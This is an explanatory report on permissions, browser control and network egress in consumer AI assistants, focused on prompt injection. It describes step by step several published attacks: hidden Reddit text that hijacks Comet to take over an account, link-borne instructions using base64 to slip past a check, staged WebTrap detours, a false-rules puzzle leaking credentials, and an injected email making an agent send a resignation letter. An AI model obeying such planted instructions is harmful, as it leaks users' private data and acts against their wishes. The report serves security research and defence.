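# Network and Browser Permissions for Consumer AI Assistants: Security Risks, Consent and Default Settings

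## What are assistants asking permission to do?

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, the consumer assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, started out as chatbots. A person typed a question and a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, wrote an answer. By late 2026 all four can also open web pages, click, type and use other software on the user's behalf. An assistant that uses tools like these to carry out a task in several steps is called an agent.

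Much of this concerns two permissions, browser control and network egress. Browser control lets an assistant read pages, open tabs, click and type. Network egress is traffic that leaves the environment where the assistant works, for example when code it has written contacts an outside server. Users grant both through separate prompts and switches in the operating system, the browser and the assistant, and often can't tell from the wording how much they are allowing.

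### One errand, from advice to action

Suppose a person wants a hotel in Lisbon for three nights in March, close to a railway station and under 150 euros a night. A chatbot with no tools can use what it learned in training to suggest a district and name a few hotels, but it can't look up this week's prices, and the person does the searching, comparing and paying. The chatbot receives only the text of the question, so about the worst it can do is give bad advice.

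Web search improves the advice. The provider's servers run the query and pass the results to the model, so nothing on the user's computer needs to change. Suppose the user then asks for a spreadsheet that ranks twenty hotels by price and walking distance. The assistant writes a short program and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and servers its code can reach. If the program needs a software library that the sandbox lacks, it has to fetch the library from an outside server, which requires network egress.

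Checking whether a hotel room is free usually means entering dates on the hotel's site, setting filters and submitting the search. An assistant needs control of the browser to do this. It may also need access to the user's account, because members' rates may appear only after a login. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists booking travel as a sample task for auto browse, the feature that lets Gemini operate Chrome. Google also says that its agent Gemini Spark can, with permission, use saved logins to sign in to loyalty programmes.

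The makers handle payment differently. OpenAI has ChatGPT ask before it confirms a booking, Google may hand the final transaction back to the user, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars Claude from purchases altogether. After the booking, the agent might add the stay to a calendar and email the details to a travelling companion, which requires access to the user's calendar and email accounts, or copy the cost into a budgeting program, which may require control of the desktop.

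By this point the agent has read many hotel descriptions, guest reviews and advertisements written by strangers. Any of them could contain a prompt injection, which is text or images from a third party that an AI model treats as instructions. An attacker who plants one in a review gains much more from an agent with access to a mailbox than from a chatbot that can only reply. The agent may send private data to someone who should not have it, which is called exfiltration, or make a booking the user did not want. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a guide to the company's agent for office work, an attack can succeed only if Claude can both read material from outside the user's trusted sources and take actions that would harm the user. The hotel errand meets both conditions as soon as the agent works in a browser where the user is logged in.

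### The kinds of access

The steps of the errand differ in whose computer does the work and in whose name the assistant appears to the hotel.

Web search requires the least permission from the user. In Cowork, the tool that fetches pages runs on Anthropic's servers and can reach only search results and addresses that the user has shared. A site it visits, such as a hotel's, receives a request from a data centre without the user's logins.

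Code in a cloud sandbox also runs on the provider's machines, but a program that the model wrote determines what is sent and where. The usual reason for allowing this, given in Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, is that the code installs packages (ready-made pieces of software) from public collections such as npm and PyPI. Anthropic also warns that instructions hidden in a file or on a website could lead Claude to read data from a connected source and send it out of the sandbox in a network request. An allowlist limits where data can go by listing the only sites or servers that the software may contact. Some sandboxes run on the user's own computer instead. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the user lists the files and network domains that commands may access and the operating system enforces the list, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

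Browser control takes several forms. An extension adds the assistant to a person's existing browser, where it works with their tabs and logins. Google and Microsoft build the agent into the browser, which gives it much the same access. Google's auto browse, for example, can access the same sites as the user, including those where they are signed in. OpenAI and Anthropic also put a browser inside their desktop apps. ChatGPT's version keeps its own browser state and takes nothing from the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

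A cloud browser runs on the provider's computers and can keep working after the user turns off their laptop. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, describes one with its own cookies and sessions, separate from any browser on the user's device. For the hotel booking, the user types a name and password into a secure form whose contents the model cannot see, and the agent then continues the booking. Each login lasts until it expires or the user clears it, so a person who uses the agent on the websites of a hotel, an airline and an electricity company in one month may leave the cloud browser logged in to all three accounts.

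A connected account lets an assistant request messages or files directly from a service such as Gmail, Google Drive or Slack, without using a browser. The user first authorises a link between the assistant and the service, which Anthropic calls a connector. Many assistants make these links through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data.

Desktop control, which Anthropic calls computer use, is the broadest of these permissions. The assistant takes screenshots, locates buttons and text fields, and clicks and types. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* (November 2026 version) warns that no sandbox separates Claude from the user's applications. Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, and uses the screen when neither will do. Anthropic attributes this order to speed and reliability rather than safety, though it also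 means that Claude uses the broadest access last.

### Logins, cookies and origins

The choice of browser matters because an agent needs no password for sites where the browser is already signed in. After a login, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests. While the cookie remains valid, the site treats those requests as the user's own. This state is called a signed-in session.

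According to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, Copilot can use the cookies in Edge, so it is signed in to sites where the user is already signed in. Microsoft blocks Copilot from accessing saved passwords, autofill data and the wallet. This usefully limits what the agent can collect, but it doesn't protect accounts that are already signed in.

Browsers also enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port from which a page comes (for most purposes, one website). Under this policy, code on the hotel's page cannot read the mail in the next tab, but an agent with access to both tabs can, because it reads pages as the user would. A large part of the agent's job is carrying information between sites, such as copying the confirmation number from the hotel's page to the calendar.

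Writing on behalf of Google's Chrome security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) says that an attacker who takes over an agent that can interact with arbitrary sites can in effect use it to bypass the barriers Chrome maintains between sites. Parker considers this especially serious in a browser on the user's own machine, where the user is logged in to their accounts.

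### Three layers of permission

The operating system controls what one program may do to the rest of the computer. On a Mac, a program that tries to take control through the accessibility features triggers an alert, and the user must switch it on in the system settings, according to Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*. An assistant that controls the desktop needs this Accessibility permission to click and type, and the Screen Recording permission to see the screen. ChatGPT needs both, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, and Anthropic requests both for Claude Code. The Eclectic Light Company's *Manage privacy protection for network devices and others* (2025) lists a related permission, Automation, which lets an app control other apps and so reach the documents inside them. None of these permissions distinguishes between websites, such as a hotel's and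 a bank's.

The browser controls permissions for extensions and websites. When someone installs OpenAI's extension, Chrome may ask permission to "read and change all your data on all websites", and to access browsing history, bookmarks and downloads. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* listed these permissions in June 2026, when the extension was still named after Codex, the company's coding agent. Claude's extension needs access to Chrome's debugger, a tool meant for software developers. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains that this access lets Claude click buttons, type and take screenshots.

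The assistant also asks for permission itself, and these requests relate most closely to the user's task. By default, OpenAI's extension asks before it interacts with each new website. Anthropic lets the user choose whether to approve each action, leave the checks to Claude, or have no checks.

Permission at one layer may mean little at another. Chrome's permission for the OpenAI extension covers all websites from installation. If the user later refuses the agent access to a bank's site, OpenAI's software records the refusal, but Chrome's permission does not change, so the assistant's own checks have to keep the agent off the site. OpenAI also treats access to a website in the cloud browser separately from approval of a consequential action there, such as confirming the hotel booking.

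Refusing access through one channel can also leave another open. Google warns that Gemini in Chrome can use a broad range of sites even where the user has not connected the related app, so declining to connect Gmail may not keep Gemini out of a mailbox that is signed in on the browser. Cowork's network egress setting has a similar gap. It does not apply to web search, web fetch or MCP connections, and Anthropic counts Claude in Chrome as an MCP connection. Switching egress off therefore stops the sandbox's code from contacting the internet but does not restrict the browser.

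When Claude controls a user's desktop, it may click a link in a mail program and open Chrome, even though the user never allowed it to use Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the new window but cannot stop the link from opening.

The word "network" also causes confusion. On macOS, the Local Network permission determines whether an app may find and communicate with devices on the user's local network, according to Apple's *Control access to your local network on Mac*. Chrome has had a similar prompt for websites since version 142. The University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission* gives printers, routers and smart devices as examples of what a site might try to reach. Neither permission covers ordinary internet traffic, so refusing both does not stop an assistant's code from contacting a server abroad.

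Refusing an operating-system permission blocks only the access that depends on it. ChatGPT can read the contents of some other Mac programs through the Accessibility permission, and OpenAI notes that withdrawing it in the system settings disables the feature for those programs. This does not affect the Chrome extension, which uses Chrome's permissions. Microsoft links browser permissions more closely to the assistant's activity. A website's existing permission to use the camera or location still applies when Copilot opens the site, but Edge suspends it while Copilot clicks, searches or scrolls there.

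### The products in late 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a full browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* reported that it ran on the Mac and used Chromium, the open-source engine behind Chrome. Atlas had several competitors. MacRumors' *Microsoft Edge 'Copilot Mode' Brings More AI to Your Browser Tabs* (2025) grouped it with Edge's new Copilot Mode, Opera's Neon, Dia, and Comet, the browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Google launched auto browse in Chrome in January 2026 (9to5Google, 2026).

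Atlas had an agent mode for paying users. According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or use saved passwords. A logged-out mode let it work without the user's existing cookies. In January 2026 OpenAI added a way to import cookies and other site data from Chrome.

ChatGPT Atlas lasted less than ten months. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI gave users about 30 days to save their data before the browser stopped working on 9 August 2026, and told them to treat cookie and session files as sensitive. *Sunsetting ChatGPT Atlas* quotes an announcement by OpenAI's James Sun, who said that the replacements drew on what the company had learned from Atlas users. TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026) linked the shutdown to OpenAI's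 plan to combine its tools in a single app.

Atlas's functions moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, while ChatGPT Work, the company's mode for longer tasks, has the cloud browser. Some of the old limits no longer apply. In the desktop app's built-in browser, for example, ChatGPT can start downloads, though it may ask before saving a file. People who used one browser with one set of logins now choose among three setups, and their choice determines which accounts the agent is already logged in to.

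| Product | Where the browser runs | Logins available to the agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, cloud browser | OpenAI's remote computer | Only those the user has made in the cloud browser | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT, built-in browser | Desktop app on the user's computer | Only those made in that browser | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT, Chrome extension | The user's Chrome | Those in the user's Chrome profile | OpenAI |
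| Claude in Chrome | The user's Chrome | Those in the user's Chrome, including pages behind a login | Anthropic |
| Gemini, auto browse | The user's Chrome | Those in the user's Chrome | Google |
| Gemini Spark, remote browser | A separate remote browser | The task stops at a login page until the user takes over | Google |
| Browse with Copilot | The user's Edge | Those in Edge's cookies, without access to saved passwords | Microsoft |

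Most people still need a subscription to use browser control. OpenAI doesn't include its cloud browser in the Free and Go plans, Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome on all its paid plans, and Microsoft is starting with Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States. Google allows 20 auto browse tasks a day on its AI Pro plan and 200 on AI Ultra. Network egress is available more widely, as Anthropic gives Claude's code sandbox network access to approved package sources on the free plan as well.

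## How can a web page give an assistant orders?

When a user asks an agent to summarise a page, the software around the language model assembles one input. It usually contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, a record of the agent's actions so far and the content of the page. The model receives this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. In an agent, the prediction may be a command to click a button or open an address. The software carries out the command, adds the resulting page to the input and runs the model again.

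Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *WebTrap*, a study of attacks on browser agents, describe this loop in notation. At step *t* the model's input is

x_t = (g, h_{t−1}, o_t)

where g is the user's goal, h_{t−1} is the history of earlier pages, actions and reasoning, and o_t is what the agent sees now. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the whole of x_t. An attacker who writes a guest review on a hotel site controls part of o_t. One step later the review belongs to the history, so it can still affect the agent's choices after the agent has moved to another page.

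Developers can mark where a page's content begins and ends, and they can train a model to give the user's words more weight than anything on a page. Both measures make the model less likely to follow instructions a stranger has put on a page, but it still might, because it processes the marks together with the rest of its input, and an attacker can imitate them.

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the security firm's April 2025 audit of Comet, which Perplexity commissioned before the browser's launch. The testers wrote pages with text that imitated a system message, a message from the user, a security check or directions for summarising the page. In every exploit, the user asked only for a summary, and the agent sent the user's Gmail messages to a server that stood in for an attacker's. One exploit used two pages. A fake user message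 on the first page sent the agent to the second and stated that the user had authorised it to share personal data there. The instructions on the second page relied on that authorisation.

Another exploit used a fake system warning, which worked with three accidental spelling mistakes in it. When the testers corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. The agent's different responses therefore did not come from a rule about who had written the text.

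### Brave's attack on Comet

Perplexity's security lead said that the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. Comet came out on 9 July 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe an attack that their employer, the rival browser maker Brave, reported to Perplexity 16 days later. It ran as follows:

1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit and puts instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it.
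2. The user opens the Reddit post and clicks Comet's button for summarising the page. Comet passes part of the page to the model along with the request, and the hidden instructions go with it.
3. The agent opens the user's Perplexity account page and copies the email address.
4. The agent goes to a variant of Perplexity's web address that counts as a different site, so the existing login does not apply. It asks to log in with the copied email address, and Perplexity emails the user a one-time password.
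5. The agent opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the password.
6. The agent posts the email address and the password as a reply to the attacker's comment. The attacker can now take over the Perplexity account.

The user did nothing after clicking the summary button. The attacker did not need to control Reddit or know the user's Gmail password. The user could have done each step in the same browser, so the barriers between websites did not help. Chaikin and Sahib trace the flaw to step 2, where Comet gave the model page text without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. They also ask why a feature that summarises Reddit discussions should be able to open a mailbox.

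This attack worked on Comet as it was in July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix on 27 July, which Brave found incomplete the next day. By 13 August the vulnerability appeared to be fixed. Brave published the details on 20 August, then added a note that further tests had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack. PPC Land quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying that the vulnerability was fixed and that the company had worked with Brave to fix it. Both statements could be true, since Perplexity could have blocked the route Brave demonstrated without stopping every attack of the same kind.

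By October 2025, Brave's researchers had found a way to hide instructions in screenshots, which users of Perplexity's Comet browser could take of a website and ask questions about. The researchers wrote the instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background, which people could barely see but text recognition could extract and pass to the model. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib called indirect prompt injection a "systemic challenge" for AI browsers in general. Brave was developing its own agent and had a commercial reason to point out a competitor's faults, but Perplexity's security team also wrote, on 22 October 2025, that prompt injection remained unsolved across the industry.

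### Instructions in a link

In October 2025, the security firm LayerX disclosed CometJacking, an attack that used a link and needed no malicious page. A web address could include a question for Comet's assistant, so opening the link started a conversation. Olejnik, an independent researcher, notes that Comet treated the click as if the user had typed the instruction.

The link in LayerX's tests also contained a setting that made the assistant consult its memory of the user instead of searching the web. One link got the assistant to copy messages from the user's connected email account and send them to LayerX's server. Another did the same with calendar invitations. Perplexity had a check meant to stop sensitive data from leaving, but the link included an instruction to convert the data to base64 first, a common encoding that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. The check did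 not recognise the encoded data as sensitive.

Separating the user's instructions from page content, as Brave had recommended, would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker's text arrived where the user's instructions belong. Part of the flaw can be fixed conventionally, without relying on a language model's judgment, if the browser puts text from a link into the question box and waits for the user to press Enter.

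LayerX reported the problem on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report as not applicable. *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that the company gave TIME a different account. A spokesperson said that LayerX had worded its report poorly and had not answered requests for clarification, and that Perplexity had later found the issue independently and patched it. The spokesperson also said that nobody had ever exploited the flaw, a claim that rests on Perplexity's word.

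### A detour in the middle of a task

WebTrap, an attack that Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, is designed to make an agent carry out the attacker's task partway through the user's, then return and finish what the user asked for. This makes the attack harder to notice, because if an agent abandons a hotel search to forward someone's email, the user gets no hotel and may start asking questions.

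The attacker places up to three pieces of text along the agent's route. The first looks like a harmless navigation hint and gets the agent used to following directions on the site. The second presents the attacker's goal as a step the user's task requires. The third directs the agent to carry out that step, then return and resume the task. A separate language model writes the texts to fit the surrounding pages and resemble system notices. The attacker never asks the agent to drop the user's task. On a hotel site, for example, a text might claim that the agent must confirm the guest's identity on another page before it can see the rates.

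Liu and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments modelled on GitLab, Reddit and a file system. Their main experiments used an agent running on the model DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and they did not test a commercial browser product. On the longest GitLab tasks, the agent completed the attacker's whole goal in 66.7% of runs. It completed the user's task in 75% of runs, compared with 95.8% without an attack. Across the long web tasks, it completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task in 47.6% of runs, compared with 17.5% under the best of the older attacks.

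They then repeated the long GitLab tasks with five defences:

| Defence | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 29.2% | 58.3% |
| Warning at every step | 12.5% | 58.3% |
| Reminder of the user's goal at every step | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Filter that checks only suspicious pages in detail | 4.2% | 50.0% |
| Filter that checks every part of every page | 4.2% | 58.3% |

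The filters almost stopped the attack, but the agent then finished the user's task only about half the time. In the file system, both filters stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of the users' tasks.

Part of the explanation may be that agents tend to continue what they have started. In the file tests, the deeper the agent had gone into the folders, the more likely it was to carry on in the same direction, and the worse it became at confirming that a correct path was correct. Liu and colleagues argue that the early texts exploit this tendency, because the agent has already followed several instructions by the time it meets the harmful one.

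These percentages call for some caution. They move in steps of about 4.2 points, which suggests 24 runs per setting, so small differences between defences mean little. The researchers also simplified the harmful operations so that an agent would not count as safe merely because it lacked the skill to complete them. Their attacker knows the layout of the public part of the site and can write on several pages along a planned route, whereas someone who can post a single hotel review may not have that control. The experiment does show that a hijacked agent can still complete the user's task, so a finished booking is poor evidence that the agent did nothing else.

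### A game with false rules

LayerX named its BioShocking attack after the video game *BioShock*, in which the player's character has been brainwashed into accepting a false reality. In the attack, the user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, so the agent has to reply that two plus two equals five to continue. Once the agent has learned to give wrong answers, instructions on the page direct it to open another address and copy the contents of a text box. That address redirects to the user's work repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The agent copies login credentials from the repository and hands them over as part of the game.

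LayerX tried this on ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and three smaller browsers, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. All six agents leaked the credentials, which for the test were a harmless text file. Mascellino (2026) reported the results in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* on 24 June 2026, but the tests were older. LayerX had notified Perplexity on 20 October 2025, OpenAI and the three smaller companies ten days later, and Anthropic on 26 January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic tried a patch that failed, and the other three companies did not respond. OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas.

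The puzzle complicates the advice that an agent should ignore instructions on web pages. The user asked the agent to play the game, which required following its rules, so the attacker only had to add a harmful rule to the legitimate ones.

LayerX says the agents stopped applying their normal limits once they believed they were in a fiction. The agents' displayed reasoning fits this explanation, but the test doesn't isolate the cause, because LayerX reports no run in which the same redirect followed an honest puzzle. It also doesn't give the number of attempts per product. Trail of Bits had already used a similar redirect without a game in April 2025, when a fake CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs) led Comet's agent to Gmail. The redirect may also explain much of BioShocking's success, since the agent set out for a page in the game and arrived in the user's private repository.

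### Can the flaw be cured?

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection. Many websites use commands in the language SQL to pass what a visitor types to a database. If a site pastes the visitor's words directly into a command, the visitor can type something that the database executes, and may be able to read or change all its data. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they fix the command in advance and send the visitor's words separately as a value. The database never interprets that value as a command.

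Language models do not distinguish instructions from data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 8 December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it. The recruiter sees the CV as data and the scoring request as an instruction, but the model handles both in the same way, by predicting the next token from all the text so far. Developers can try to detect injections, train the model to prefer real instructions or mark the CV as data, but he regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

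The comparison explains the cause well, since in both cases someone supplies data that the system carries out as an instruction. It does not extend to the remedy, and browser agents add a reason beyond the one David C gives. A database never needs to treat a visitor's name as an instruction, but an agent booking a room does need to follow some directions on the hotel's page, such as a note to choose dates before selecting a room. Even if the page's text were perfectly labeled as such, the agent would still have to decide which of its directions serve the user, and WebTrap and BioShocking both exploit that decision.

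David C sees a "good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly cured, but this is a judgement about current language models, and he offers no proof that a different design could not do better. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites, and better defaults came only after about a decade of breaches and leaks. He expects a similar wave of attacks if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

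OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) likewise says that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained a language model to search for attacks on Atlas, and one attack it found used an email in the user's inbox that contained instructions for the agent. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

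OpenAI retrained the agent's model against these attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. It says that firm guarantees are difficult but that repeated rounds of searching for attacks and retraining can substantially reduce the risk. OpenAI was promoting Atlas at the time, so its admission carries some weight, but low expectations also suit a company that may have to explain later failures. If these attacks are like scams, success includes limiting the harm from those that work. People still fall for fraudulent emails, so banks limit transfers and check unusual payments as well as warning customers.

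David C makes a similar case for agents. He treats a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into using its privileges on their behalf. If developers can't prevent this, they can restrict what the model can do. The restrictions should come from ordinary software that applies fixed rules, because an attacker who has misled the model may well mislead a second model that supervises it. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

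Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) separates an injection attack into stages. An injection alone can plant false information in a conversation, which may mislead the user. If the agent can also send data out, the attacker can obtain the chat history. Stealing email or files also requires tools that fetch private data. Removing any one of these abilities prevents that theft, even if the model treats everything the attacker wrote as true.

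Perplexity fixed a later flaw in Comet by stopping the agent from opening addresses that lead to files on the user's own computer. TechRadar's *The attack requires no exploit, no user clicks* describes how researchers at the security firm Zenity used malicious calendar invitations to make the agent send out passwords and files, an attack that became public in March 2026. The block applies whether or not the agent recognises an invitation as malicious, but it protects only files on the computer, not a mailbox open in another tab.

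Broader limits block more of the agent's useful work. David C cites a simple rule, from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. If the rule were applied strictly to the hotel errand, an agent that had read a stranger's review would have no more access than the stranger has. It could not leak the user's email, but it also could not log in for the members' rate or add the stay to the calendar. A looser rule might let the agent use only the hotel account, but a malicious review could still get it to book the wrong room.

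## What can a hijacked assistant reach in a signed-in browser?

An attacker who hijacks an agent in someone's browser can use every account already signed in there. By comparison, a thief with the password to that person's hotel account can try to log in to only one website, and may still be stopped if the site requires a code from the owner's phone.

The password manager 1Password requires anyone signing in on a new device to enter both the account password and a Secret Key, a code generated on the user's own device that 1Password cannot recover. But in the setup that Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes, 1Password's browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the browser in to the 1Password website. An agent in that browser could open the stored passwords without knowing either secret.

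A hijacked agent can also do more with several accounts together than with each one separately, because it can move data between them. If one is a mailbox, the agent can collect emailed login codes, as in Brave's attack on Comet, or password reset links for accounts that aren't open in the browser. The attacker loses access when the agent stops or the sessions expire, unless they have already used it to gain more lasting access, such as by setting a new password.

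### The University of Washington study

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, University of Washington computer scientists Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how well browser agents keep websites apart. They ran their experiments in late January and early February 2026 on seven products: Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Firefox's AI mode and Perplexity's Comet. They tested Atlas with and without its agent mode.

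Many of the tests used an iframe, a window inside a web page that shows another page, often from a different site. Advertisements are commonly displayed this way. The researchers made a page that said Alice likes cats, and embedded a frame from a second site that said she likes horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice likes. An agent that mentioned horses had read across the boundary between the two sites. Other pages tested whether agents could read background tabs, type into forms or see a password that the browser displays as dots. The researchers counted a single success as a capability. When an agent failed or refused, they tried at least three more times in new chats.

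| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Types when the user asks | Reads a masked password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Atlas, without agent mode | No | Through chat memory | Only after switching to agent mode | No |
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, through auto browse | No |
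| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI mode | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Four products (Atlas in agent mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet) could both read a frame from another site and type into a page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call these abilities the preconditions for an attack. If a malicious page also gets the agent to follow its instructions, the agent can copy private text from another site into the attacker's form. The separation between sites is then only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. Meeting the preconditions does not mean that a product was successfully attacked.

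The researchers completed the theft only on Atlas. Their page told the agent to include the frame's contents in its summary and enter the summary in a form, which was then automatically sent to the attacker's server. They also made the attack work in reverse, with a malicious frame taking text from the page around it. This second version is more worrying because many ordinary pages carry advertisements from strangers, while many sites with private data refuse to appear inside another site's page or don't receive the user's cookies there. The University of Washington compares it to an advertisement on an email site taking information from the user's emails.

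Gemini, Claude and Comet refused to follow a plain instruction written on a test page. In a separate demonstration, Claude followed instructions from a frame and used JavaScript to change the page around it, but only after the researcher had confirmed this in the chat. Claude was the only product in the study that could insert its own code into a site, so Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution users against it.

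An agent's memory can also carry information between sites. Near the end of the experiments, Comet could list seven animals that Alice liked, gathered from earlier pages and conversations. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that a fake bank page could similarly leave a false telephone number in an agent's memory, which the agent might later give to a user who asks how to call the bank. They did not test this, but it would not require a prompt injection.

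The products with fewer powers did better largely because a hijacked agent would have had less to misuse. Firefox sent the model only the text of the outer page, and only when the user clicked a button for a summary. Copilot did not seem to detect frames and could not type, although it was the only agent that freely read tabs from different sites. These limits don't help someone who wants an assistant to book a hotel, and an update can remove them. Gemini could not type into pages in the early experiments, but gained the ability when auto browse arrived in late January. Browse with Copilot can now click and scroll in Edge, so the study's favourable result for Edge may not apply to that feature. Microsoft also helped fund the research through gifts. The researchers have published their test pages, so others can check the results fairly easily.

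### Was an attack really shown?

OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not contain an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Google, Microsoft and Brave acknowledged the findings, and Anthropic had not replied by publication. The researchers' and the university's accounts differ on whether Perplexity and Firefox declined the report or did not answer.

The objection is largely right about the evidence. Roesner and Kohlbrenner stole nothing through Gemini, Claude or Comet, and on Atlas they used a simplified injection on pages they had built themselves. But they were asking what the browser would still protect if an injection succeeded, and a more sophisticated injection would not have changed the answer.

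Others had already shown that some of these products could be hijacked. Brave had taken over a Perplexity account through Comet in 2025. After Atlas launched that October, researchers showed that a few words in a Google Doc could manipulate its agent (Fortune, 2025). Zenity sent OpenAI two complete attacks on Atlas on 11 January 2026, before the Washington tests began. The objection is stronger about probability, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner's results indicate how much an attacker could take from each product but not how likely an attack is to succeed.

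### Old web attacks in a new form

Trail of Bits reached a similar conclusion in January 2026 by attacking several agentic browsers. It did not name the browsers because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure, so readers can't check whether a particular product was affected or has since improved.

Trail of Bits divides an agent's surroundings into four trust zones. The first is the agent's conversation, including its history and working notes. The second is the outside company's servers, where the model usually runs. Each website the user visits is a zone of its own, and the rest of the internet makes up the fourth. Trouble starts when a tool moves data between zones without adequate checks, which can happen in four ways:

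| Trail of Bits' term | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | From the internet into the conversation | A PDF makes the agent recommend a company that does not exist |
| Context in | From the user's websites into the conversation | The agent reads a private page |
| Reverse context in | From the conversation into the user's websites or browser | The agent logs the user in to an attacker's account |
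| Context out | From the conversation to the internet | The agent opens an address that contains the user's data |

A hijacked assistant can sign the user in to an account the attacker controls. Trail of Bits made a page that contained a login link for such an account. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and silently switched the user to the attacker's account. Someone who didn't notice could then enter private information there, where the attacker could read it.

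Trail of Bits compares its attacks to two old web security problems. One is cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a trusted website to deliver code that runs as though it were part of the site. The testers achieved much the same effect with an Instagram direct message. When the user asked for a summary of the last message, the agent followed the instructions in it, collected contact names or parts of other messages, and sent them out. Any site that shows text from other users could carry such an attack.

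In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a malicious page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in. The site accepts the request because it carries a valid cookie. Websites commonly prevent this by putting a secret token in each form, which a page from another site cannot read. An agent gets around this defence because it opens the real page and uses the real form. It can also read the result and pass it on, which a classic forgery usually cannot do. In Trail of Bits' test, instructions from one source made the agent fetch a name from a second site where the user was logged in, then leak it.

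As a quick fix, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies. The user would log in again there when a task required it. Developers could also replace broad tools with narrow ones, such as a tool that works only with Gmail. Or they could show users the exact text that goes to the model, though the firm doubts that many people would read a long document before accepting it.

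Its main long-term proposal extends the same-origin policy to the agent's conversation. The browser would keep a list of every site and file that has contributed content. While the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. Once the list has one site, the agent may contact only that site. Once it has two, the agent may contact none, since nobody can tell which of them influenced the model. An agent that had read a hotel's page could check dates there but could not open the user's calendar. The rule would have blocked the theft of the name from another site. It would not fully stop the Instagram attack, because an agent that can use Instagram's own chat could send the stolen data to the attacker without leaving the site.

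### Zenity's demonstrations

On 3 March 2026, Zenity (2026) disclosed the first attacks in a group it calls PleaseFix, which were against Comet. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, its researchers presented attacks on Comet, Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge. Zenity describes many of them as "zero-click", meaning the user clicks on nothing malicious. The user still has to give the agent an ordinary task that leads it to the attacker's text.

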